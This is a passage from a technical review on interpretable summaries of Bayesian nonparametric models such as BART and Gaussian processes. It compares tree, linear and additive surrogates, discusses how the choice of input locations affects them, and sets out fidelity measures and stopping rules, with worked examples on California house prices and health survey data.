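Node harvest did slightly better than the BART summaries on body fat, as did BATrees on auto mpg, and BATrees tied with them on wine quality to two decimals. The BART summaries were usually smaller, so they offered a better trade-off between size and accuracy overall, but their large gain over BATrees came from one data set. The methods also differed in both the full model and the way they simplified it, so either could explain a difference in error. On the baseball data, the forest's own error was 756, about the same as the ten-leaf BART summary's, so BATrees lost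 the accuracy when it reduced the forest to one tree.

On other data sets, a single tree was less accurate than the forest. For bike rentals, the forest had an error of 682, and the error of BATrees was a third higher even with 34 leaves on average. On auto mpg, it was 20% higher.

The same method can explain a single prediction if the locations are random points near the case being predicted. The usual alternative is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a short linear function around the case. Afrabandpey and colleagues fitted trees of depth 3 or less to a BART model. The trees used just over two inputs on average, so LIME was allowed two. The trees matched BART more closely, with an average squared error of 2.94 against LIME's 4.86 on Boston house prices and 0.010 against 0.014 on auto risk. In a footnote, they report that LIME with three inputs did better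 than the trees on both, at 2.48 and 0.006. The trees' advantage therefore depends on measuring simplicity by the number of inputs, and many readers would readily accept one more coefficient.

### Adding slopes to the leaves

A tree can represent a slope without dozens of steps if each leaf contains a small linear function instead of a constant. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways to simplify a forest, including SLIM (surrogate locally interpretable models), which uses such leaves. SLIM chooses each split by how well separate linear functions fit the data on its two sides. It came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of 28 regression data sets.

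A single linear function was also hard to beat using trees with constant leaves. The linear function ranked among the best three methods on 14 of the 28 data sets, although it beat SLIM on only three. Most of the trees had to keep at least 10% of the training cases in each leaf, which limited them to ten leaves and puts constant-leaf trees at a disadvantage on smooth functions. But ten leaves is about as many as most people would want to read.

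SLIM came out ahead in a comparison that counted its splits but not the coefficients in its leaves, so its trees take more reading than the split counts suggest. A tree with five leaves and ten inputs in each can contain 50 slopes. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend the single linear function when it is about as close to the forest as SLIM is, because the same coefficients then apply everywhere.

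Ordinary trees ranked higher on the 39 classification data sets, where the target is a category. The best method on average was inTrees, which extracts an ordered list of if-then rules from the forest, followed by two kinds of single tree. But these rankings don't include the linear function, which was used only for regression, or SLIM, whose software can't handle categories.

### Different trees, similar predictions

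Posterior draw C from the earlier example shows why trees are unstable. Its values (−1, 2, 5) lie on a straight line. A tree with one split can separate either the input −1 or the input 1 from the other two inputs, and both splits leave a squared error of 4.5. A tiny change in the draw would therefore determine which threshold the reader sees, but it would barely move the least-squares line.

Fitting the tree to BART doesn't seem to fix this. Afrabandpey and colleagues took ten bootstrap samples (random samples drawn from the data with replacement) from each of six data sets and compared the resulting trees in pairs. They counted two trees as agreeing at a node if both split on the same input, and as agreeing more if the split points were close. A score of 1 means no agreement.

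Trees fitted to the outcomes scored between 0.68 and 0.84, and trees fitted to BART scored between 0.62 and 0.83. The difference was credible only on body fat, where the outcome trees scored 0.71 and the BART trees 0.62. On auto risk, the BART trees were slightly less stable. Afrabandpey and colleagues conclude that the BART trees are more stable, but the main finding is surely that both kinds of tree changed a great deal from sample to sample.

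A tree's predictions can be much more stable than its splits. Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Prediction*, repeatedly fitted trees to health data from 3,683 people to predict a measure of blood sugar. Ordinary trees always used the same two predictors, which the forest ranked near the top, but their other choices varied. Even so, their predictions differed no more between fits than those of a competing method that used the same seven predictors every time. An unstable tree may therefore approximate f well, though readers should not read too much into its particular splits.

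### Attaching uncertainty to a tree

Trees from different draws may have different inputs, thresholds and numbers of leaves, so the analyst can't collect matching numbers into an interval, as they can with the slopes of a linear summary. Averaging the trees would make the summary unreadable.

Afrabandpey and colleagues illustrate uncertainty with logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, rather than with trees. Their full model is a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, and each approximate posterior draw gives one weight per pixel. Early in training, the weights on the upper loop of a digit pointed to a 3 in some draws and an 8 in others. After training, the direction was mostly the same across draws, but the size of the weights varied.

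One remedy is to keep the splits of the point summary and recalculate only the leaf values for each draw. In the three-draw example, the best one-split tree for the posterior mean puts the inputs −1 and 0 in one leaf and the input 1 in the other. Averaging each draw within these leaves gives (0.5, 4) for draw A, (1, 3) for draw B and (0.5, 5) for draw C. The second leaf is higher in every draw, and with a thousand draws the analyst could report an interval for the difference. Woody and colleagues treat linear summaries similarly, keeping the choice of inputs fixed. The intervals leave out the uncertainty about where to split, which may be most of the uncertainty in a tree summary.

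Another remedy is to keep the collection of trees and show its most typical members. Chipman, George and McCulloch proposed this in *Making sense of a forest of trees* (1998), twelve years before their BART article. *C443* (Sies, Van Mechelen and Meers, 2023) gives the 1998 paper's measure of the distance between two trees, which is the share of pairs of cases that one tree puts in the same leaf and the other separates. The two equally good trees for draw C disagree about two of the three pairs, so their distance is 2/3.

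Sies and colleagues describe software that sorts trees into clusters and represents each cluster by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the rest, which a person can read like any other tree. They warn that trees can group cases alike while splitting on different inputs. If the distance measures only how cases are grouped, the inputs in the medoid tree don't describe the cluster. In *Managing Multiple Models*, Chipman, George and McCulloch (2001) similarly select a few good but dissimilar trees, with regressions in the leaves, to show different aspects of Boston house prices.

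These methods need trees that each predict the outcome on their own, as in a random forest. The trees in BART don't, so even the most typical one would explain very little. A BART user would first have to fit a summary tree to each posterior draw and then find the medoid of those summary trees.

Recent work on forests also builds a new tree, called an artificial representative tree, from the forest's splits. Each step adds the split that brings the new tree closest, on average, to the forest's trees. This was the method that kept the same seven predictors in the blood sugar data. Its distance measure compares which inputs the trees use, so some of that consistency follows from the design. The ordinary trees predicted blood sugar slightly better.

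Mairhöfer and colleagues add a prediction interval to each leaf, based on the prediction errors for a separate set of cases that fall in that leaf. A 95% interval needs at least 19 such cases per leaf. Some leaves in their tests had fewer, so their intervals were infinitely wide. The intervals describe how much individual outcomes vary within a leaf. They don't show how uncertain a full model is about the leaf's average, or whether the split belongs there.

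A single representative tree may also miss patterns that appear in only part of the forest. In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) therefore clustered the forest's trees and took one representative from each of up to ten clusters. Averaging more representatives generally brought the predictions closer to the forest's and made them more stable. But a score that combines prediction error with a penalty for every leaf usually got worse as they added trees, and a reader who has to average ten trees loses most of the simplicity of a single tree.

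## At which inputs should the summary match the model?

A simple function can't match a complicated one everywhere, so the analyst has to decide at which inputs the match matters. In the earlier three-draw example, the locations were −1, 0 and 1, and the least-squares slopes of the draws were 2, 1 and 3. An analyst who cares only about inputs from 0 to 1 would drop the location −1, and the same draws would have slopes 3, 2 and 3. The average slope rises from 2 to 2.67, although the data and the full model haven't changed.

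Weights have the same effect more gradually. If location i has weight w_i, the best linear summary of a draw f has the coefficients

$$\beta = (X^\top W X)^{-1} X^\top W f,$$

where W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. Dropping a location means giving it a weight of zero. Without a penalty only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so we can rescale them to add up to one and treat the locations as a probability distribution over inputs. Linero and colleagues define their additive summary this way, as the additive function with the smallest average squared difference from the model under a "reference distribution" G. They suggest using the people in the data, or a subset of them, as G. In their election analysis, an area with many sampled residents then counts for more than an area with few.

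When the fit includes a penalty, the number of locations also affects the summary. Listing every location twice doubles the sum of squared differences but not the penalty, which halves the effective strength of the smoothing. Averaging the squared differences instead of summing them avoids this.

Woody and colleagues distinguish three choices. Using all the observed inputs gives a global summary, and using only those in some region gives a local one. Using inputs with no observed outcomes, such as next year's loan applicants, gives a summary of the model's predictions for them. The analyst can also draw synthetic inputs from a chosen distribution.

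The observations used to fit the model sometimes supply too few locations. When Hahn and Carvalho fitted 88 inputs to 80 observations of the protein data, they used the input values of all 96 observations as locations, because 80 locations can't determine 88 coefficients. If a data set has no spare inputs, they say, the user can add arbitrary representative points "without loss of generality". That is true of a linear model's complete summary, which reproduces the model at any locations, but not of a shorter one. For the earlier pair of inputs, with variance 1 and coefficients of 0.5, dropping one input loses 5% of the variation at locations where their correlation is 0.9, but half at locations where they are uncorrelated. Arbitrary points can therefore change which inputs a shorter summary keeps.

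### One curve, many slopes

Even the complete linear summary depends on the locations when f is nonlinear. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the best linear slopes change with the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function is nonlinear.

Take f(x) = x², with x spread uniformly over an interval from a to b. Let m be the midpoint and h half the width, and write x = m + hu, where u is uniform between −1 and 1. Then

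$$x^2 = m^2 + 2mh\,u + h^2u^2.$$

Since u and u² are uncorrelated, the best line reproduces the middle term and misses all the variation in the last one. Its slope in x is 2m, or a + b. The middle term has variance 4m²h²/3 and the last has variance 4h⁴/45, so

$$R^2_\gamma = \frac{15m^2}{15m^2 + h^2}.$$

| Interval | Best slope | Summary R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 0.99 |
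| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 3 | 2 | 0.79 |

All four slopes are right for their intervals, but the slope of zero could mislead a reader into thinking that x has no effect. The summary R² of zero is a warning against that reading, which is a good reason always to print it with the slope.

Buja and colleagues conclude that two studies with the same inputs and outcome can report different slopes without contradicting each other, if the function is curved and the studies cover different ranges. They also conclude that a straight line tends to look better over a narrow range. In the formula, R² approaches 1 as h shrinks, provided that m isn't zero. But a smaller region is not always easier to summarise. The interval from −1 to 1 lies inside the interval from −1 to 3 and has a much lower R².

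The observed inputs are usually a sample from a population, and the projected posterior omits the uncertainty this adds. Suppose f(x) = x² and x follows a standard normal distribution, so that the best linear summary over the whole population has a slope of zero. A formula in Buja and colleagues' paper implies that the slope computed from 100 randomly drawn inputs varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(10/100), or 0.32, even if f is known exactly. A projected posterior at those 100 inputs would then have zero width, which is correct for those inputs but overconfident about the population. An analyst who uses synthetic inputs can reduce this error by drawing more of them.

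Puelz, Hahn and Carvalho (2016), in *Variable Selection in Seemingly Unrelated Regressions with Random Predictors*, compare random and fixed predictors in a model that explains 25 stock portfolios with ten market-wide factors. Nobody knows next month's factor values, so they let the predictors vary along with the model's parameters. When they instead fixed the predictors at the observed values, the posterior for the accuracy lost by shortening the summary became narrower, and the same stopping threshold then kept more predictors.

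### Additive curves can absorb an interaction

Correlation between the inputs affects additive summaries in a less obvious way. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. The formula is a pure product, and yet

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2 - \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The first two terms are additive. If the inputs are strongly correlated, x₁ and x₂ are usually nearly equal, so the last term is small and an additive function fits well.

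To find the best additive function, use the covariances of normal variables. The covariance of x₁x₂ with x₁² is 2ρ, the variance of x₁² is 2, and the covariance of x₁² with x₂² is 2ρ². By symmetry both curves have the form c(x² − 1), and least squares requires 2ρ = c(2 + 2ρ²), so c = ρ/(1 + ρ²). These curves explain a variance of 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²) out of a total of 1 + ρ², which gives

$$R^2_\gamma = \frac{4\rho^2}{(1+\rho^2)^2}.$$

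An unpenalised additive summary therefore explains 0% of the product's variance at ρ = 0, 64% at ρ = 0.5 and 99% at ρ = 0.9. The inputs' means also matter. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that a product is a pure interaction only when its inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero. If x₁ and x₂ are independent but each has a mean and standard deviation of 1, the additive summary explains two thirds of the product's variance.

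So a high additive R² may only mean that interactions matter little for the input combinations that are common among the locations, not that the model has none. At ρ = 0.5 both curves are U-shaped, and a reader would conclude that extreme values of either input raise the prediction. But at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2 the summary predicts 2.9, while the true value is −4. Such cases are rare at that correlation, so they barely lower the R².

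Pairing values of x₁ and x₂ at random would remove their correlation. *The SKIM-FA Kernel* (2021), which develops a Gaussian process with readable main effects and interactions, gives an example. An imaginary drug lowers body mass index by (100x₁x₂ − 50)%, where x₁ and x₂ are standardised measures of exercise and protein consumption with a correlation of 0.9. The average over the real population is a fall of 40%. After random pairing it is a rise of 50%, because the average now includes many people who exercise a great deal and eat little protein, a combination that is rare in reality. The additive summary R² would also drop from 99% to zero.

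Lengerich and colleagues argue that main effects and interactions are meaningful only with respect to a distribution of the inputs, and that this should be the true distribution. Since the true distribution has to be estimated, they consider equal weights for every cell of a grid, the frequencies in the training data, and a smoothed version of those frequencies. The true distribution is surely the right choice for describing a population. But someone who wants to know what the model has learned, including what it would predict for an unusual patient, has a reason to give rare combinations of inputs more weight than they have in the data.

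### House prices in three parts of California

Woody and colleagues' main application has both nonlinearity and correlated inputs. The data come from the 2011 American Community Survey and cover 7,481 census tracts, which are small areas used for official statistics. The outcome is the log of a tract's median house value, and the five inputs are log median household income, log population, the median number of rooms per home, longitude and latitude.

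The full model is a Gaussian process. Its kernel is the squared-exponential one given earlier plus a linear part,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} a_j x_j x'_j.$$

They estimated the kernel's parameters and the noise variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, then held the kernel's parameters fixed while drawing 1,000 functions from the posterior. The model explains 83% of the variation in log house values.

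Besides searching for a good summary of the whole state, they asked whether what determines prices differs from place to place. They computed linear summaries for three metropolitan areas: Greater Los Angeles (Los Angeles and Orange Counties), Fresno County, and the Bay Area (which they defined as San Francisco and San Mateo Counties). They also computed summaries for each county in those areas, for three San Francisco neighbourhoods and for one tract in one of those neighbourhoods.

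The neighbourhoods contain only eight to twelve tracts each, too few to estimate several slopes reliably. Woody and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 synthetic tracts for every area. They drew the coordinates uniformly within the area, and income, population and rooms from a three-dimensional normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the real tracts in that metropolitan area. For the single tract, they kept the real coordinates in all 1,000 copies and varied only the other three inputs. They evaluated all 1,000 posterior draws at the synthetic tracts and projected each draw by least squares.

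Income had a smaller effect on predicted house values in the Bay Area than in Los Angeles or Fresno. Population had a positive effect in the Bay Area, and its slope differed notably between the three areas. The slopes also varied considerably within San Francisco. House value, income and population are all in logarithms, so an income slope of 0.4, for example, would mean that a tract with 1% more income has a predicted house value about 0.4% higher.

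Among the metropolitan areas, the linear summary had the highest R² in Fresno and the lowest in Greater Los Angeles. Smaller areas generally had a higher R², partly because location varies less within them. If the effect of income depends on a tract's location, a summary of a large area has to average many different income slopes. At a single location there is only one income relationship to approximate, though it may still be curved.

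The posteriors for the slopes were wider in the smaller areas. A likely reason is that a summary of a large area averages over many places, so the model's errors in distant places partly cancel. A single neighbourhood has fewer places to average over, and fewer real tracts nearby to constrain the function. The range of incomes can't explain the difference, because the synthetic tracts in a neighbourhood have the same income distribution as those in the whole metropolitan area. With real data from a narrow range, the slopes would be even more uncertain. The slope between two points a distance 2h apart is the difference in f divided by 2h, so for a given uncertainty about that difference, halving the distance doubles the uncertainty about the slope.

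Los Angeles County was an exception, with a lower summary R² than Greater Los Angeles, which contains it. Woody and colleagues suggest that prices in such a sprawling county may be too complex for one linear function. They may be right, but R² is a ratio, as the interval from −1 to 1 in the table above illustrates. Adding Orange County could raise R² by adding variation that a linear function captures well, even if the misfit inside Los Angeles County stays the same.

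### Implausible inputs and extrapolation

The recipe for synthetic tracts samples uniformly over the map. Real tracts cover more land where fewer people live, so the recipe gives thinly populated land more weight than the real tracts would. In Los Angeles County that land includes mountains and desert, and the extra weight on it could also have contributed to the low R². Within an area, the recipe draws income independently of location, like the random pairing in the weight-loss example. Many of the predictions are therefore for tracts unlike any that exist, such as a very poor tract in the middle of a very rich neighbourhood. The advantage of drawing income this way is that two neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area have the same distribution of incomes, so a difference between their slopes must come from how the model treats their locations.

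The single tract is the extreme case, because its summary describes how the predicted price there would change across a thousand combinations of income, population and rooms, but the data contain only one combination for that tract. The predictions for the others depend on the model's assumption that nearby tracts with other incomes behave similarly.

A model's predictions far from its data depend on how the model is built. BART's splits lie within the observed range of each input, so every draw is flat beyond that range. With a single input, a linear summary at such locations would have a slope of exactly zero in every draw. The slope's credible interval would then have zero width, which would suggest certainty about something on which the data contain no information.

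The Gaussian process for California behaves differently far from the data, where the squared-exponential part of its posterior mean fades to zero and only the linear part remains. A linear summary of the posterior mean would have an R² close to 1 there, because the prior made the function linear. The individual draws would still vary a lot, so the projected posterior would show some of the uncertainty. A high R² or a narrow interval does not prove that the locations are sensible in either model.

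As a simple precaution, the analyst can compare the synthetic inputs with the observed ones, checking combinations of variables as well as each variable separately. For a Gaussian process, the analyst can also check whether the posterior standard deviation of f is much larger at the synthetic inputs than at the observed ones. This check is weaker for BART, because its uncertainty stays the same beyond the edge of the data as at the edge. When there are enough real cases, it is safer to use them and give more weight to those near the point of interest. LIME-type methods also weight by closeness, but they apply the weights to sampled neighbours, as *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) describes.

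### Testing how much the choice matters

Changing the locations doesn't require refitting the full model, so trying several sets is cheap. *Models as Approximations II* (2016), the sequel to Buja and colleagues' paper, has a systematic way to do it for ordinary regression. To examine the slope for input j, the analyst gives each case a weight from a bell curve centred at some value ξ of that input:

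$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(x_{ij} - \xi)^2}{2s_j^2}\right),$$

where s_j is the input's standard deviation. The analyst refits the regression with ξ at each of the nine deciles of the input and plots the slope against ξ. If the function is linear, the plot should be flat apart from noise. For f(x) = x² with standard normal inputs, the unweighted slope is zero and the reweighted slope equals ξ, so the plot rises from −1.28 at the lowest decile to 1.28 at the highest.

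Their example uses counts of homeless people in 505 census tracts of Los Angeles. In the unweighted regression, the slope for the percentage of minority residents was 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.17, which looks like no effect. After reweighting, the slope was negative where the percentage was low and positive where it was high, a change of sign they call statistically significant. The R package *maars* (2021) produces these plots, including versions that show how one input's slope changes when the weights depend on a different input.

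The same test works for posterior summaries. The analyst projects every posterior draw under each set of weights, instead of refitting to resampled data. Subtracting one slope from the other within each draw then gives a credible interval for their difference, as in the search for interactions.

For California, comparing the synthetic tracts with the real ones would be useful, at least in counties with enough tracts. So would drawing each synthetic tract's income from nearby tracts rather than from the whole metropolitan area, and comparing the results. Woody and colleagues report neither comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between the Bay Area and Los Angeles depends on how they generated the synthetic tracts.

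Reweighting one input at a time can still miss a region defined by several inputs together. Woody and colleagues fixed their areas in advance by geography and leave open how to find the areas where effects differ. The SLIM trees described earlier are one possible way to find them, because each leaf is a region with its own slopes.

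## How much fidelity is lost, and when is a summary good enough?

A summary can look good on summary R² but poor on interval inflation (φ), or the reverse. Woody and colleagues report two summaries that each reproduce 76% of the variation in the full model's function. The linear summary of the simulated two-input grid widens prediction intervals by 7.6%, while an additive summary of California house prices widens them by 40%.

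### Reading the two measures together

Summary R² compares the summary's errors with the variation in f, while φ compares them with the noise. The approximation given earlier connects them. To derive it, split each prediction error into noise, ỹ − f, and misfit, f − γ, then square and average. Dividing by σ² and dropping the cross term (twice the average product of noise and misfit) leaves

$$(1+\phi_\gamma)^2 \approx 1 + (1 - R^2_\gamma)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\sigma^2}.$$

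The cross term is close to zero for new outcomes because their noise is unrelated to the summary. It can matter at the training inputs, where a model that shrinks its predictions leaves some signal in its residuals. A simple summary often misses part of the same signal, which makes φ larger than the formula suggests. Hahn and Carvalho's excess error, √(σ² + average squared misfit) − σ, has no cross term and is in the units of the outcome. Dividing it by σ gives the approximate φ above.

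Each published pair of R² and φ implies a value for the ratio Var(f)/σ². Summaries of the same model should imply the same ratio, so comparing these values checks the approximation.

| Summary | Summary R² | φ | Implied Var(f)/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated grid, linear | 76% | 7.6% | 0.65 |
| Simulated grid, additive | 82% | 5.7% | 0.67 |
| US crime, six inputs | 95% | 5% | 2 |
| California, linear | 66% | 57% | 4.3 |
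| California, additive | 76% | 40% | 4.0 |
| California, additive with a longitude-latitude surface | 81% | 35% | 4.3 |

The ratios agree well within each study. They also explain why the linear summary loses so much more accuracy in California than on the grid. It misses 34% of the variation in f in California and 24% on the grid, a factor of 1.4. Most of the difference comes from f varying about 6.6 times as much relative to the noise in California.

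The ratio also determines how high the summary R² must be. To keep φ below 10%, the missed share must be below 0.21 divided by the ratio. That requires an R² of about 95% in California but only 68% on the grid.

With very noisy data, φ is too lenient a test for anyone who wants to understand the model. In the six-input simulation described earlier, the true function's variance was about 0.09, or 18% of the noise variance of 0.50, so even a constant would widen the intervals by only about 9%. The additive summary, which missed a large interaction and had an R² of 61%, would widen them by 3% or 4%. An analyst who looked only at φ would have had no reason to search for the interaction.

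When there is very little noise, a summary can have a high R² and still predict much less precisely than the full model. If f accounts for 99% of the variance of the outcomes, a summary with an R² of 99% still widens the prediction intervals by 41%. So summary R² matters most for understanding what the model has learned, and φ matters most for predicting with the summary.

### The search procedure

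Woody and colleagues don't expect the first summary to be good enough. They propose a loop:

1. Fit the full model, check that it fits the data well, and keep its posterior draws.
2. Choose a summary class and predictive locations that suit the question, then compute the point summary and the projected posterior.
3. Compute summary R² and φ, with their posterior distributions.
4. Fit a regression tree to the summary residuals and see which inputs it splits on.
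5. If R² is reasonably high and the tree finds little, stop and interpret the summary.
6. Otherwise enlarge the class, for example with a joint term for inputs near the top of the tree, or narrow the locations. Then return to step 2.

Only the first step fits the full model, so each further round takes little computation. The analyst can keep several summaries, or give up if no readable class comes close enough. Of the two remedies in step 6, enlarging the class gives a more complicated description of the same cases, while narrowing the locations gives a simple description of fewer cases.

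Without a penalty, a larger class of summaries always fits at least as well as a smaller one, so fit alone can't determine when to stop enlarging the class. *Bayesian subset selection and variable importance for interpretable prediction and classification* (2021) proves this for linear summaries. Adding an input never increases the squared difference from the full model's predictions, so choosing by expected loss alone always selects every input. A stopping rule needs something else, such as a penalty for complexity or a test on held-out data.

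*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the trade-off as minimising the fidelity lost plus λ times the summary's complexity, which could be the number of inputs, the depth of a tree or the number of rules. Here λ is the amount of fidelity a reader would give up for one unit of simplicity, and no data set contains that number. The unit of simplicity is also unclear once the summary has curves and surfaces. Counting inputs works for a linear summary, but it doesn't measure how much harder a three-input surface is to read than a two-input map.

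### House prices across California

The California analysis follows the loop closely. Woody and colleagues first summarised their Gaussian process with a linear function of all five inputs, which had an R² of 66% and a φ of 57%.

The slopes of this poor summary had credible intervals that were on average about 30% narrower than the confidence intervals from an ordinary regression on the outcomes. Narrow intervals here mean that there is fairly little posterior uncertainty about which linear function fits best, but they are not evidence that a linear function fits well.

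Replacing the straight lines with curves raised R² to 76% and lowered φ to 40%. Woody and colleagues then fitted a residual tree up to four levels deep. Longitude and latitude were at the top of the tree, while income and the number of rooms appeared only in nodes with few tracts. Population appeared in a tiny node, so they dropped it from the search. That left four inputs and six possible pairs. A joint surface for longitude and latitude improved the summary far more than any other pair, raising R² to 81% and lowering φ to 35%.

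A second residual tree still split mainly on longitude and latitude, but it also suggested that the effect of income varies with location. Adding a second surface, for income with either longitude or latitude, gave no clear gain, because the posterior distributions of R² and φ overlapped with those of the simpler summary. A joint term for all three inputs did, but they left it out to keep the summary readable. They stopped at 81% and concluded that the trend in prices is "somewhat close to additive", apart from the interaction between longitude and latitude.

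Stopping there makes sense for readability, since a map and three curves fit on one page. The map is probably easier to read than separate curves for longitude and latitude, so adding it improved fidelity without making the summary harder to read.

The case is weaker on fidelity. The summary misses 19% of what the model has learned after filtering out the noise in house prices. A φ of 35% means the summary explains only about two thirds of the variation in log house values, compared with 83% for the full model.

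Part of that loss may have been avoidable. Woody and colleagues suggest that the second tree kept splitting on longitude and latitude because the surface was too smooth. It had 30 basis functions for the whole state, too few to follow price differences between neighbouring parts of a city. More basis functions would have made the map sharper without giving the reader more to look at, but Woody and colleagues don't report trying this.

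The overlap between the posteriors is also a poor reason to reject the second surface. Suppose adding it raises R² from 79% to 80% in one draw and from 83% to 84% in another. The ranges overlap, but the gain is one percentage point in both draws. The analyst could have used the within-draw differences described earlier to check whether the gain was consistent, and then decided whether it was large enough to justify another map.

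The statewide summary also has a single income curve, so it can't show the regional differences in the effect of income that Woody and colleagues found when they summarised smaller areas.

### Self-assessed health at two sample sizes

Linero (2026), in *Defensive Model Expansion for Robust Bayesian Inference*, applies a similar workflow to the US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. The outcome is how people rate their own health, and the inputs are age, body mass index (BMI), education, income relative to the poverty line, region, sex, marital status, race, seatbelt use and smoking. The full model adds a BART ensemble to a linear function, under a prior that pulls the ensemble towards zero unless the data support it.

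Linero fitted this model to random samples of 1,000 and 8,000 people. With 1,000 people, the linear summary had an R² very close to 100%, and its predictions were almost identical to the full model's. With 8,000, R² was still fairly high, but the linear summary no longer captured all the patterns in the full model.

Both samples come from the same population, so the true relationship can't be linear in one and curved in the other. The smaller sample had too little evidence to move the model away from the linear relationship its prior favours. As with additive summaries of small data sets, a summary R² near 100% may only mean that there were too few data for the model to capture a more complicated relationship. Any report that a linear summary is adequate should also state the sample size and what the prior favours.

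For the larger sample, Linero tried a summary with spline curves for age, BMI and income, plus interactions of age with BMI and of age with income. Its R² was over 98% for the posterior mean and centred on about 96% across the posterior draws. The first figure is higher partly because averaging removes some of the variation specific to each draw. Linero puts the improvement over the linear summary at roughly 10%, so the linear summary's R² must have been in the high eighties.

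A residual tree was then used to find people whom the new summary described badly. The largest average error was for white people with a family income below 121% of the poverty line. The summary's predictions for them were on average 0.036 units higher than the full model's, compared with a residual standard deviation of about 1. Linero considers this adequate, and notes that an interaction between income and race could improve the summary.

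*Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Mediation Effects with Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles* (2023) uses the same survey and codes health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). On that scale, the summary describes this group as very slightly less healthy than the full model does. For people left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual health was 0.445 for a tree-based model and 0.419 for a linear one. The tree-based model thus explains about 20% of the variance, which makes Var(f)/σ² about 0.25. By the approximation above, a linear summary with an R² of 87% would widen prediction intervals by less than 2%.

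Even with 8,000 people, the linear summary was good enough for prediction. It was also good enough for estimating the average effect of BMI, because the posterior for the BMI slope still agreed with that of an ordinary linear regression. The larger summary is useful for seeing how the effect of BMI changes with age, which a linear summary can't show.

### Stopping rules

Woody and colleagues let the user decide whether a summary is good enough. Linero also says that the required R² depends on the purpose, and that prediction needs a higher value than a broad scientific conclusion, but offers guide values for descriptive work. Above roughly 0.99, the summary and the model are "essentially interchangeable". Around 0.95, the summary is close but imperfect, and at much lower values, richer structure than the summary captures may matter.

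By these values, the spline summary of the health data is close and the California summary falls well short. An additive summary can reach this level. *Bayesian Nonparametric Quasi Likelihood* (2024) reports an R² between about 0.95 and 0.98 for additive summaries of a BART model of medical spending by 9,426 women. But the guide values don't account for noise. An R² of 0.95 corresponds to a φ of about 0.6% in the health data and 10% in California, so anyone using these values to judge a summary for prediction should also check φ.

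Analysts can also start with a good summary and simplify it. *A Unified Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Ordinal, Survival, and Density Regression* (2025) summarises a model of depression levels using age, education, income, marital status and sex, then drops one input at a time. Summary R² fell most when income was dropped. Such a fall is strictly a loss of fidelity, although the paper describes it as a loss of predictive accuracy. The effect on predictions again depends on the noise. The comparison still shows how much fidelity each simplification loses, which readers need to know to choose between them.

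Another informal method is to plot the lost fidelity against the size of the summary and choose the size at which the curve bends. McLatchie and colleagues find that these bends are usually too gradual to be much help. They prefer rules based on predictive accuracy, including the one described earlier that allows the expected log predictive density to fall by at most 4.

That rule behaves very differently from the guide values. If a summary has normal noise, with the variance enlarged to cover the misfit, its log predictive density falls by about log(1 + φ) per observation, or about n log(1 + φ) over n observations. Both figures ignore overfitting and posterior uncertainty.

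| Summary | Observations | Summary R² | φ | Approximate total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crime, six inputs | 47 | 95% | 5% | 2 |
| US health, splines with two interactions | 8,000 | 98% | 0.2% (inferred) | 20 |
| California, additive with a longitude-latitude surface | 7,481 | 81% | 35% | 2,200 |

Only the crime summary passes. The health summary is closer to its model and widens the intervals far less, but it fails because even a tiny loss per observation adds up over 8,000 observations. In California, a summary would need a φ of about 0.05% to pass, which no readable summary is likely to achieve. The rule is sensible for its original purpose of finding a smaller model that predicts as well as the full one, but when the data set is large, it is much too strict for a summary that people will only read.

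*Bayesian subset selection* takes a more flexible approach for linear summaries. It uses ten-fold cross-validation to find the list of inputs with the lowest prediction error. For every other list, it computes the posterior probability that the list's error exceeds the best list's by less than a margin η, using the same simulated outcomes for both. It accepts the lists for which this probability is at least ε and reports the smallest of them.

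The defaults are η = 0% and ε = 0.10, so a list is kept unless the posterior probability that it predicts worse than the best one is above 90%. With more data, smaller differences pass this threshold, so the default has the same weakness as Hahn and Carvalho's 90% rule. But the user can set η to, say, 5%, which allows intervals about 2.5% wider than the best list's. This rule is better than the others because the user can choose separately how much loss to accept and how sure to be.

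Linero defends the subjectivity of judging a summary "adequate" as a strength, because it forces the analyst to ask what the model is for. Linero also says analysts should settle the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with the people who will use the results, and advises against testing whether the nonlinear part of the model is exactly zero. Such a test may lack power, and a nonlinear part that is almost certainly not zero can still be too small to affect the predictions.

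No single threshold suits every purpose, as the health data show, but this reply doesn't fully answer the objection. An analyst who chooses the standard after seeing the summaries can stop at whichever one supports the most convenient conclusion. Analysts could prevent much of this by writing down the purpose and the largest acceptable error beforehand, or by publishing the R² and φ of every summary they try, as Woody and colleagues do for California.

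### When the full model is the problem

A high summary R² is no evidence that the full model is good. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a neural network to medical insurance costs and approximated it with a linear function. The linear function had an R² of 92% against the network's predictions but only 67% against the actual costs. An ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the costs reached 78%, and the network reached 87%.

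This gap is surprisingly large. If all the figures refer to the same cases, the difference between the best line for the costs and the best line for the network is the best linear approximation to the network's errors. That approximation would have to explain 11 of the 13 percentage points of variance that the network leaves unexplained, so adding it to the network would raise R² to 98%. Either the network was badly biased, or the surrogate was not the best line for the test cases.

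The cross term in the φ formula can reveal such problems. The approximation predicts a φ of about 24% for the insurance surrogate, while the actual errors give 59%. When φ is much larger than summary R² implies, the full model's errors are related to what the summary leaves out, and the analyst should check the full model before interpreting it or the summary.

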